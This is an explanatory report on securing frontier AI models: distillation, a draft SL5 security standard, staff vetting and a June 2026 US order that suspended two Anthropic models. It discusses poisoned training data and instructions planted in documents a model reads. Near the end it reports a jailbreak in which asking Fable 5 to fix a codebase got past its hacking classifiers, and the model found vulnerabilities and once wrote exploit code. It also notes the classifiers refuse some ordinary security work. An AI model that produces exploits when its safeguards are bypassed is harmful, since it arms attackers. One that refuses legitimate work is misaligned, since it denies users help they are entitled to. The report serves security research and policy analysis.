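Distillation avoids all of these defenses because the rival trains its own model on answers the company sells. Similarly, a classified document would lose its protection if the agency sold accurate summaries to anyone with a credit card, however strictly it limited access to the original.

A distillation attack requires little data. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on difficult tests of coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript contains 20,000 tokens, they total about 400 megabytes, one five-thousandth of the weights file. A single unit of 1,000 streams would send that much in a little over an hour under the strict cap, so a bandwidth cap cannot be used to distinguish a distiller from any other busy customer.

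Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through ordinary queries typically perform well below the model they imitate. However, much of the research they cite is from 2023 and 2024, and a rival that already has a strong model needs less improvement to match the original. Anthropic's definition also shows that a distiller does not need to reproduce the whole model, because copying its ability to help with hacking or biology would be enough to matter. In rare cases, queries can reveal weights directly. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that recovered the exact weights of a model's last layer through its public interface, though that layer is a small part of the file.

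Companies try to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. The most valuable part is the reasoning a model writes as it works, because another model can learn from it how to reach the answer. Anthropic has shown customers summaries of this reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. It also uses a smaller model to paraphrase much of the text that Fable 5 writes between actions, such as running a program and reading the result.

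Anthropic tested these defenses by training other models on transcripts from its live service. The protected transcripts improved the student models clearly less on coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. According to rud.is, the company describes the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

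The remaining options are to limit who may use the model, how much they may ask, or what they may see, and each makes the service less open. A company could check customers' identities and watch for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. But Anthropic expects such limits to make stealing the weights more attractive to rivals that can no longer learn enough from the model's answers.

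## What would the strictest protection look like, and which models could live under it?

OpenAI and Anthropic are well short of SL5, the level meant to withstand the strongest states. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that rated both companies at or just below SL3, which would stop criminal groups but not a capable intelligence service. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report, including Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

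The most detailed public plan for reaching SL5 is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the rules for secret government facilities to AI companies. Version 0.1 came out in March, and no later version appears to be public.

### Who wrote the draft, and what it is for

The drafters belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project started in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Security*, a conference talk that May, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people. By the following March, 100 people were working on the technical side alone, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The drafters thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the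 National Security Agency, but note that contributing does not imply endorsement.

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to adopt it within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to adopt it now. Version 0.1 therefore covers only things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, new chips and a staff vetting program. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported in 2024 that RAND thought the necessary measures could take five years, which would mean about the same date.

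That may be too late for the kind of company the drafters mainly wrote for, one close to automating its own AI research. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI will probably reach that point before any company reaches SL5, unless something changes. The drafters expect attackers equivalent to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion.

### A sealed network with stricter rooms inside

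The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 network, has no connection to any outside network. Researchers use it from secure offices, which may be in a city such as San Francisco, and encrypted lines connect those offices to the data centers. Each line has two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart warned in 2025 that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside the machines, and the offices let them work without moving there.

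Weight enclaves form the inner layer. They hold the weights and the few programs that need to read them, which train the model, run it, adjust it and study its inner workings. A researcher on the outer network can send a question to an enclave and get the model's answer back, but cannot open the weight file. Experiments that the model designs run on confined machines in the outer network, which keeps untested AI-written code out of the enclaves.

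Most of the rules have a clear ancestor in classified practice, and each slows some part of an AI company's work.

| Rule in the draft | Classified practice it follows | Work it slows |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Air-gapped Secret and Top Secret networks | Downloading software, using outside services, answering customers |
| Weights only in enclaves, each in one building | Compartments with their own accredited rooms | Training one model across several sites |
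| Only tested and signed programs in an enclave; no interactive coding | Approved-software lists and authorizations to operate | Debugging; research on a model's inner workings |
| Hardware cap on data leaving an enclave; larger transfers on encrypted drives | Controlled transfer points and couriers for classified media | Copying checkpoints; saving detailed results |
| SCIF-style buildings, with shielding and no wireless devices | Intelligence agencies' construction rules, and TEMPEST, the program against stray emissions | Renting ordinary data centers, video calls, working from home |
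| Two authorized people present at all times; two approvals for operations on weights | Two-person control of nuclear weapons and the most sensitive cipher keys | Repairs, night shifts, urgent fixes |
| Screening of all incoming data in separate holding systems | Checks on media entering a classified network | Refreshing training data, reading new research |

The draft is stricter than the government in some places. The government requires hardened, alarmed conduits for unencrypted traffic leaving a SCIF, and the draft also requires them for encrypted traffic leaving an enclave. The racks that hold the most sensitive models need shielding that cuts the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

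The draft is also looser than the rules for a SCIF. It lets the company's own chief security officer, rather than a government official, certify the building, and private vetting replaces a government clearance.

### The work that would slow down most

Training across several sites would suffer badly because the sites must constantly exchange weight updates. Under the draft, no network may link two enclaves directly, and anything too big for the outflow cap has to travel on an encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround for reinforcement learning, in which each site would train separately and staff would carry the updates between sites once a day.

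An update can be as large as the weights. For the 2-terabyte model used as an example earlier, sending one at 100 kilobytes per second would take 231 days, while a courier could carry it in a coat pocket. If couriers carried updates once a day, a three-month run would combine the work of its sites about 90 times, compared with many thousands of times in an ordinary run. It's an open question whether a frontier model trained that way would be any good. Training at one site is easier, but it suits a company that owns a very large data center better than one that rents capacity in many places, as Anthropic does.

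Couriers would handle finished models much more easily. The illustrative service with 20 buildings needs 120 deliveries of new checkpoints a year, which a van could make. Each building could have its own enclave with its own copy.

Debugging and research on a model's inner workings depend on quick trial and error. Inside an enclave, somebody would have to test and sign each new program before it ran. If approval took a day, 20 successive attempts would take 20 working days instead of an afternoon. Researchers could do some of the early work on less capable models, which the draft lets them keep outside the enclaves, but they would have to study a problem that appears only in the strongest model inside one.

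The outflow cap also affects a company's own AI agents, which may write code all day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for a weaker model to carry out. This would greatly reduce the data sent out, but anyone checking the reasoning for signs of bad behavior would have to do so inside the enclave, with approved software.

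Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten staff once leave is included, so the two-person rule would require only about 200 people for 20 buildings. The escort requirement is harder to meet, because anyone without the strictest level of vetting, including the chip manufacturer's technicians, needs an escort the whole time.

### What the draft leaves open

Some of the hardware does not exist yet. The draft calls for AI chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt everything they send to other chips and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of this, and commercial manufacturers generally do not promise protection against physical attack. There is also no standard defense against an attacker who combines individually harmless operations to leak the weights. Features like these have to go into a chip before its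 design is final, so companies would need to negotiate with manufacturers years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable chips will be available in time as an open question.

They are also unsure whether long-distance lines can be made safe against a strong state, even with two encryption devices on each. If the lines prove secure enough, the rule about drives could perhaps loosen and training could spread across sites more normally. Otherwise, a courier would still be needed.

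Incoming data is another weak point, because an attacker can hide poisoned examples in text that a company will train on, or instructions in a document that a model will read. The draft requires the company to hold all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed what the software flags. But the drafters concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

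The draft leaves each company to set its own outflow cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it fears. It assumes that the weights are far larger than the answers that need to come out. That assumption could fail for a small, heavily used model, and the company would then need some other control.

Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether a company can vet its staff adequately without government help, and whether certifying its own buildings gives any real assurance. A firm in a hurry to use a new data center is poorly placed to judge whether the building is secure enough.

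### Why the public cannot connect

A standard government control requires organizations to separate the publicly accessible parts of a system from the rest. Thiergart and colleagues mark it as not applicable because the SL5 network contains "no publicly accessible system components". The draft covers "deployment" only in the sense of use by the company's own staff and software. A website, a phone app or a paid connection for other businesses would each need the kind of outside link that the draft prohibits.

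The lower levels of RAND's scale allow companies to offer a model to the public. SL3 mainly places demands on staff, so the model can stay online. At SL4 a company could still answer the public's questions, but it would need verified hardware in every building and a workable cap on each group of machines. No company has yet said it does all of this.

At SL5, RAND's benchmark strictly limits outside connections to the isolated network, and the Task Force draft allows none. The rules are this strict because a public service lets strangers exchange data with a program that can read the weights, and an intelligence service could spend years looking for a flaw in it. SecurityWeek quoted RAND's 2024 judgment that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible".

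In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an unsolved problem whether a company at SL5 could keep running its models for users or would have to close everything. The draft that followed ten months later leaves customers out, which settles the question for now.

Better hardware might change this. RAND suggested a device that holds encrypted weights, decrypts them only inside itself and outputs only the model's answers, much as the chip in a bank card uses a secret key without revealing it. Gekker and colleagues think such modules could allow models to be used where today's protected chips are not enough, including in highly sensitive government settings. A public service built on them would still have to withstand attacks on the device itself, and people could still use its answers for distillation.

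### Models whose users are already inside

A model suits this kind of network if it has few users and they can all work inside the network. The company's own research model fits best because its users are employees and software agents, and the company controls where both work.

Government models could also operate under the strictest protection. Claude Gov's users already work at terminals on closed networks, and an agency that trained a model on secret reports would have to keep it on one anyway. The drafters plan to map their requirements to those of Impact Level 6, which should make it easier to place an enclave on a classified network.

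Models sold by invitation fit badly with the strictest protection. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected customers, but those customers still reach it over outside connections. Under the draft, they would have to travel to a secure office, or send their problems in on a drive and wait for someone to review the answers. A drug company with one hard problem might accept that, but a security team that wants the model to scan its software every night probably wouldn't.

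### Keeping the best model and selling another

A company could seal off its strongest model and sell the public a weaker or older one. The draft allows this because each company decides which models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, and the rest can stay on ordinary systems.

Selling one model with different filters does not protect its weights from theft. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so someone who steals Fable's weights also has Mythos. To protect Mythos at SL5, Anthropic would have to take Fable off the market or train a separate model to sell.

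The lost revenue could be enormous. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from versions less than six months old, so everything older earned less than $3.4 billion. If Anthropic had offered only the older versions, many customers would have settled for them, so the loss would have been smaller than these figures suggest, but some could have switched to newer models from OpenAI and others. The SpaceX contract alone could cost Anthropic $9.3 billion a quarter, so the company would struggle to pay for its computing without its newest models.

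Delay also gives limited protection. At the rate of progress in training methods described earlier, a model trained six months ago would be about as good as one that today's methods could produce with 60% of the computing power, so a thief who took it would get most of what the guarded model offers. After two years, the old model is worth much less to thieves, but also to customers. The real gaps are wider because companies spend more on each generation, but the conflict remains, since a wider gap both protects the guarded model and drives customers to rivals.

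This assumes that ability grows smoothly, and it may not. If a new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon and the previous one cannot, serving the previous one avoids a serious danger even if it is only two months older. Holding a model back makes the most sense around such a threshold.

A company could instead make the served model weaker only in dangerous subjects, for instance by leaving some biology texts out of its training. Customers would hardly notice. This would work less well for hacking, because a model good at writing software is usually good at finding flaws in it, and many customers pay for the model's ability to write software.

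Holding a model back prevents outsiders from distilling it, since rivals cannot train on answers they never see. No defense available to a public service achieves this. But the company may undo this protection itself by training a smaller model on the guarded model's answers, which is a common way to make a good small model. The transcripts needed would pass easily through even a strict cap. The small model would then carry some of the guarded model's ability into ordinary data centers, where a rival could steal it or distill it again. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues count a guarded model's outputs among the things to protect.

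If the guarded model invents a better way to train AI, the company will want to use it for the models it sells. It could train those models inside the sealed network and take out only the finished weights, but the engineers running them outside would need to know the architecture, which RAND considers harder to secure than the weights.

### Is the value moving inside?

Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI begins to automate AI research, a frontier model will be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product. They cite OpenAI's forecast of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that AI might be only a year or two from building its successor on its own. If they are right, a company could close its best model to the public and gain more than it lost in revenue.

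Part of this is already visible in how much of Anthropic's code AI now writes. But there is no public figure for the value of that internal use, whereas customers paid the company about $33 billion in nine months. Research also brings in no money until somebody sells a result. A company that kept its best model for research would need another way to fund chips and power, such as patient investors, the government, or continued sales of its weaker models.

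The shift in value could therefore come well before the shift in cash. During that time, a company would have the strongest reason to seal its best model and be least able to afford it. The most likely compromise is a short hold, in which the company uses a new model internally for some weeks or months under strict protection, then moves it to ordinary servers and sells it. That checkpoint would lose its strict protection, but a newer one may already have replaced it internally.

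### The dispute over building it anyway

Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, argues in the Institute for Progress essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that having the tools ready would not by itself slow AI development. The essay recommends small pilot sites first, then full-scale facilities that the government would own and run with private partners, as it does the national laboratories. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for a security program, but Anthropic alone has leased equipment worth about $125 billion over five years.

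Thiergart adds that strict protection would matter even without an American lead. If China caught up, stealing American weights would matter less, but each side would have more reason to sabotage the other's models. A company that lost weeks to sabotage just as AI research began to speed itself up might never recover. Thiergart also wants the same barriers to contain a company's own models. She doubts that any barrier could hold a system far smarter than people indefinitely, though one might gain time.

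Skeptics can reply that the plan requires enormous effort and may still fail. The attackers it describes have years to look for one mistake in the buildings, chips, staff or software, while several of the defenses are still being researched. Competitive pressure also discourages any company from going first. More than two years after RAND published its scale, the two best-known companies were reportedly still at or just below SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require them to. Thiergart would rather reward companies that reach SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

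Keeping the strongest models in sealed networks would also make it harder for independent researchers to test them, and a few companies would decide alone what to use them for. The draft has no procedure for admitting outside evaluators, though a company could give them desks in a secure office.

The skeptics are probably right that no company will voluntarily run its main commercial models this way. Preparation is still useful because the switch takes six months, and at the current pace a company releases about three new models in that time. If testers discovered a dangerous ability in a finished model, a company that had waited would have nowhere suitable to put it and might already be serving it to the public. Nevo proposes that the pilot sites double as "emergency" facilities for this case. They would be able to run a model but not pretrain one, so they could be much smaller than a full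 SL5 data center, and they could serve government clients the rest of the time.

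## Can a large international engineering workforce be run on need-to-know?

Governments staff their sealed networks with cleared citizens and limit each person to the secrets their task requires. AI companies hire quickly and from all over the world, and their researchers are used to talking freely about their work.

### How a US clearance works

RAND explains that applicants for a security clearance must need classified information for their official duties and have a federal agency sponsor them. They must also normally be US citizens. Non-citizens with rare expertise can occasionally get limited access, but not to Top Secret material.

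These rules make it hard for a company to get clearances only to protect its own product. Commercial weights are not classified, so the engineers who look after them do not need classified information, and no agency has a reason to sponsor them. A government contract solves this only for the people who work on the contract.

An applicant for a security clearance first fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use, foreign travel and foreign relatives. Investigators then check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Finally, an adjudicator weighs the results against 13 published guidelines, one of which covers foreign influence. Automated checks of criminal and financial records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

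For contractors' employees, an initial Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average and a Secret clearance takes 197, according to Pentagon figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The Top Secret total includes 20 days for the paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave earlier figures of 227 and 156 days for the last quarter of 2025, but those left out the slowest tenth of cases, so comparing the two sets does not show how much the wait has grown.

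Government-wide numbers are lower. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting, gives figures for the fastest 90% of cases in early 2026. These are 148 days for the category that includes Top Secret, against a target of 75, and 85 days for the one that includes Secret, against a target of 40. All these figures need some caution, because *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found "significant data reliability issues" in the government's clearance data.

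About 80% of people being vetted can start work after a preliminary check, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. For the most sensitive jobs, that check took a little over three weeks in the spring of 2026. An AI company could copy this arrangement by letting new staff start on less sensitive work.

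Officials also hope that automation will help. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's vetting agency is using AI to make small decisions and pass them to a person. But even if the whole investigation took one day, a contractor's Top Secret clearance would still take almost five months, because the paperwork and the final decision take 146 days. The agency's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the summer. Government employers also wait for clearances. In September, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the queue at the agency that helps defend civilian government networks.

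### Hiring at a frontier company

Anthropic grew by about 4,400 people between the end of 2024 and September 30, 2026, or just over 200 a month. If every new employee had to wait 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, about 1,700 people would be waiting at any time, nearly a third of the company. This is the extreme case, because many new employees have jobs that never involve a model. But an engineer who did wait that long would miss about four model releases.

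Some staff cannot get clearances however long they wait, because they are not US citizens. No frontier company publishes the share of its staff who are not US citizens, and the available figures measure other things. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group includes people who have since become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Naturalized citizens can get clearances, though relatives in a rival country can make approval harder.

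The future supply of researchers is just as international. According to EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, seven in ten full-time students in AI-related graduate programs at US universities are from other countries. Just Security cites a count in which 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

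Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, found that the government approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. That is equal to about 4% of its current headcount, but it omits international staff who are permanent residents, hold other visas or work in foreign offices. Anthropic told investors that tighter immigration policy could hurt its ability to recruit and retain staff.

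Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, gave a much higher informal estimate in her 2025 talk. She said that an "extremely high proportion" of AI companies' technical staff were not US citizens, and that perhaps 70% of xAI's technical staff appeared to be East Asian. She described these as her own impressions from dealing with the companies. The 70% figure describes apparent origin, so it doesn't show how many are non-citizens. It is safe to conclude that a citizens-only rule would exclude a substantial minority of researchers, and possibly a majority in some teams.

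Companies have reason to worry about espionage. Thiergart mentioned a Chinese engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) calls Silicon Valley's fears of such theft "not unfounded". But it quotes Matt Sheehan, an analyst who has studied where AI researchers work, as saying that the US industry is the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent. Excluding Chinese researchers would give rivals some of the expertise that secrecy is meant to deny them.

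### Vetting without the government

Thiergart raised three objections to running AI companies on government personnel rules: clearances take too long, strict compartments would reduce productivity too much, and leading engineers will not move to remote sites. The official figures support the first objection. The SL5 draft answers the third by allowing secure offices in cities. The second is the hardest to settle, because nobody has published a measurement of how much compartments reduce productivity at an AI company.

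Thiergart and colleagues propose a private substitute for clearances, with five sensitivity levels. The company assigns each job a level based on how close it comes to the most capable models and the machines that protect them. Each level adds obligations to those of the levels below it. Every employee fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government form, and the company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use.

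| Level | Main checks and obligations |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Nondisclosure agreement; consent to monitoring; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with references; notice of travel |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights; intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the company |

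Staff at the lowest level repeat screening every 18 months, and those at the highest every 13 months. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must hold Level 5.

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private imitation of a clearance program but doubt it is strong enough. A company cannot search intelligence files or ask a friendly foreign service about an applicant. An applicant who lies on a company's form mainly risks the job, whereas lying on the government's form is a crime. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest that companies may need classified contracts, a way to receive government information or a new law.

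State law also complicates vetting. Just Security explains that California, where most frontier laboratories have their headquarters, lets job applicants request a copy of many background reports prepared by outside firms. An investigator who suspects that an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service would not want the applicant to read the report. The article suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. The June 2026 memorandum on AI security already lists vetting among the kinds of help agencies may offer.

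Export law offers a model for employing foreign staff without clearances. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Chipmakers and aerospace firms have complied with the rule for decades by writing "technology control plans" that specify who may see what, and by applying for a license when a foreign employee needs access to controlled technology. A Just Security article proposes that AI companies do the same, with light checks for most staff and close scrutiny of foreign ties for the few who could move raw weights.

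This approach judges people more by their conduct and contacts than by their passports, but nationality still affects the decision. Each license covers one employee, who must stay away from the controlled work until it arrives. Chinese citizens do not qualify for the exceptions available to citizens of many allied countries, and the government's policy is to refuse them licenses for military technology. The rules can also change overnight, as they did in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees from two models.

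### Methods are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep model weights in a few places and track who opens them, but it can't do this with what its researchers know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The same insight may exist in a few lines of code, a page of notes and someone's memory. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich's team that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

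For one study of the problem, researchers consulted 20 experts in AI and security, starting with a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They identified 44 ways to steal insights. Most could also be used to steal weights, but six are specific to insights, such as questioning former employees, drawing secrets out of someone in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts considered human spying the greatest concern. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including careless former staff and exposed passwords.

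The five insight security levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Many companies could do this without much disruption. The third level adds formal secrecy labels, codewords, a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment and a ban on personal devices for research.

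The fourth level, meant to stop most state operations, restricts employees' private lives. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit their publications and social media activity for review. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. Encryption separates the compartments, so even a planted employee can see only one area of research. The company also gives up AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.

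At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers need a government clearance or equivalent, cannot work on the insights from home, and may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that compartmentalizing work is particularly difficult in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. For instance, someone improving how a model learns may need to know how the chips divide the work and how the training data was chosen.

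The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile, though most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong protection would have serious drawbacks. A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to apply it. But a thief who has these can use the insight in every later model.

### What compartments cost the Manhattan Project

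The best-known attempt to run a large scientific project on need-to-know is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that compartmentalizing knowledge, so that each person knew what the job required and nothing else, was "the very heart of security". He also thought this improved efficiency because it kept people focused on their own work.

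Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American effort, argued after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by more than a year. He was a bitter opponent of Groves, and there is no way to test his estimate. Robert Norris's biography of Groves, *Racing for the Bomb* (2002), presents compartments partly as a way for Groves to keep control, since few others could see the whole project.

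Smaller episodes give better evidence of how much secrecy slows work. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, supervised soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. Secrecy probably accounts for only part of this ninefold difference, because the group had also found better ways to organize the work, and Feynman told the story decades later.

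Need-to-know also created a danger at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. Workers there did not know that too much of the material in one place, especially in water, could start a nuclear reaction and kill them. Visitors from Los Alamos noticed unsafe storage, and Feynman went to explain to the plant's engineers the physics that Groves had wanted to keep from them.

Los Alamos itself worked differently, in effect as one large compartment with few internal barriers. Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about problems across the laboratory. Groves disliked it but let it continue. In exchange for this openness, staff lived behind a fence on a remote mesa, with censored mail and restricted travel.

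The arrangement proved useful in 1944, when measurements showed that one of the two bomb designs would not work with reactor-produced plutonium. *Critical Assembly* (Hoddeson et al., 1993), a technical history of the laboratory, describes how Oppenheimer reorganized it within weeks around a different and much harder design. The laboratory tested that design successfully less than a year later. Wartime priority and many of the best physicists in the world also contributed, but open discussion helped because staff who already understood each other's problems could change direction faster.

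Soviet intelligence had several sources inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British delegation, and Theodore Hall, an American, both worked directly on the plutonium bomb, so a strict need-to-know rule would still have let them see much of what they passed on. David Greenglass, an American machinist with a narrower job, could supply only crude sketches, which suggests that compartments did limit the damage from some spies. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

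A citizens-only rule would have excluded Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass. Fuchs had also passed British vetting, which Groves had trusted.

### How far the comparison transfers

Judging by Los Alamos, a company should put its strongest barrier around a whole research group and let people talk inside it. The SL5 network follows a similar plan, with a sealed outer network for research and a few stricter rooms for the weights. This would preserve much of the collaboration that Thiergart fears losing, but a single well-placed spy inside could learn a great deal.

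Other conditions at Los Alamos are harder to reproduce. The war gave scientists a reason to accept isolation, and the government could draft soldiers to work there. An AI researcher can resign and take the methods to a competitor. The laboratory also had to deliver a few bombs to one customer, whereas an AI company has to support a public product while it develops the next one.

Secrecy may also gain less time in AI than it did in nuclear weapons work. A secret that delayed a rival by one or two years was a great success if the rival had to build reactors and enrichment plants anyway. AI methods improve so quickly that a rival may rediscover an insight within months, so a compartment that slows a company's own researchers by a few months could hurt the company more than a theft would. Compartments make more sense for an insight that rivals are unlikely to find soon, if managers can recognize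 one.

### The few people who need the weights

Defenders of need-to-know can answer most of these objections by applying it only to the weights file. RAND's 2024 study on weights recommended that companies reduce the number of people authorized to access it. In the hypothetical service described earlier, 50 employees could obtain the file. Watching over 20 buildings under the two-person rule would take about 200 more. If another 50 approve the software and control the keys, the strictest vetting would cover about 300 people, or 6% of a company of 5,000.

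Getting security clearances for 300 people is manageable even at the government's usual pace. A company that started eight months early could have most of them cleared, and at 15% turnover it would then need about 45 replacements a year. It might be able to fill these jobs with citizens, though it could not do the same for its whole research staff without losing many of its best people.

However, a list of 300 people leaves out important jobs. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need to read the weights, and a company cannot easily replace these few specialists with cleared citizens. Engineers who write the software that loads the weights could leak the file without opening it. Technicians in rented data centers work for other firms, and under the SL5 draft's escort rule, a company would need still more vetted staff to accompany them.

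Just Security points out that testing whether a model can help build a weapon might put controlled information on the tester's screen, even if the tester never handles the weights. A company might therefore have to exclude Chinese citizens from some of these tests while allowing them to use the model for other work.

AI agents would also need compartments. A coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may show an employee something from a project they are not allowed to see. The company would have to limit each agent to the access of the person or team it serves, which would make the agents less useful for work that spans several projects.

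The largest omission is the researchers who design new models. They know how to build the next model, but a strict rule for weights barely affects them because they can do much of their work without copying a weights file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a compromise in which a company protects its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second. That would leave a large international staff free to work together, but it would also give a foreign intelligence service that could not steal the model good reason to recruit someone who made it.

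## What happened when the US government restricted who could use a deployed model?

In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models that had been released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public regained access on July 1.

### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Fable 5, which anyone could buy, came with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking.

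Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak, which is a way past the classifiers, will therefore often unlock only harmless tasks. The same setting makes Fable 5 refuse some ordinary security work by legitimate users.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | The public and businesses worldwide | Selected security partners |
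| Safeguards against hacking | Strict classifiers with a wide margin | Fewer safeguards |
| First return after the shutdown | July 1, worldwide | June 26, for approved US organizations |
| What a thief of the weights would get | The whole model | The whole model |

Software applies Fable 5's restrictions to each request, so a serious jailbreak would give a member of the public access to what Anthropic meant only for its partners.

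### The shutdown

Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department on Friday, June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models within hours but kept older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

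Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card do not show citizenship, and even a passport would not be enough, because the directive treated permanent residents the same as citizens. Many people also use Claude without an Anthropic account, through other companies' products that send requests to the model in the background. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses to check for these hidden connections, including tools that switch automatically to the newest model. If a software agent sends the request, someone has to work out which person it is acting for.

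If a company screened 100 million users, even a check that was 99.9% accurate would misjudge 100,000 of them, and each foreigner it let through could count as an unlicensed export.

Banks verify the identity of very large numbers of customers, but they do it when someone opens an account, whereas Anthropic had only hours to verify its users. It could perhaps have kept the models running for a few customers whose staff it could check, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company cannot impose a person-by-person rule on a mass product overnight, but weaker evidence about what it could do with a year's notice.

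### The reported way around the safeguards

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

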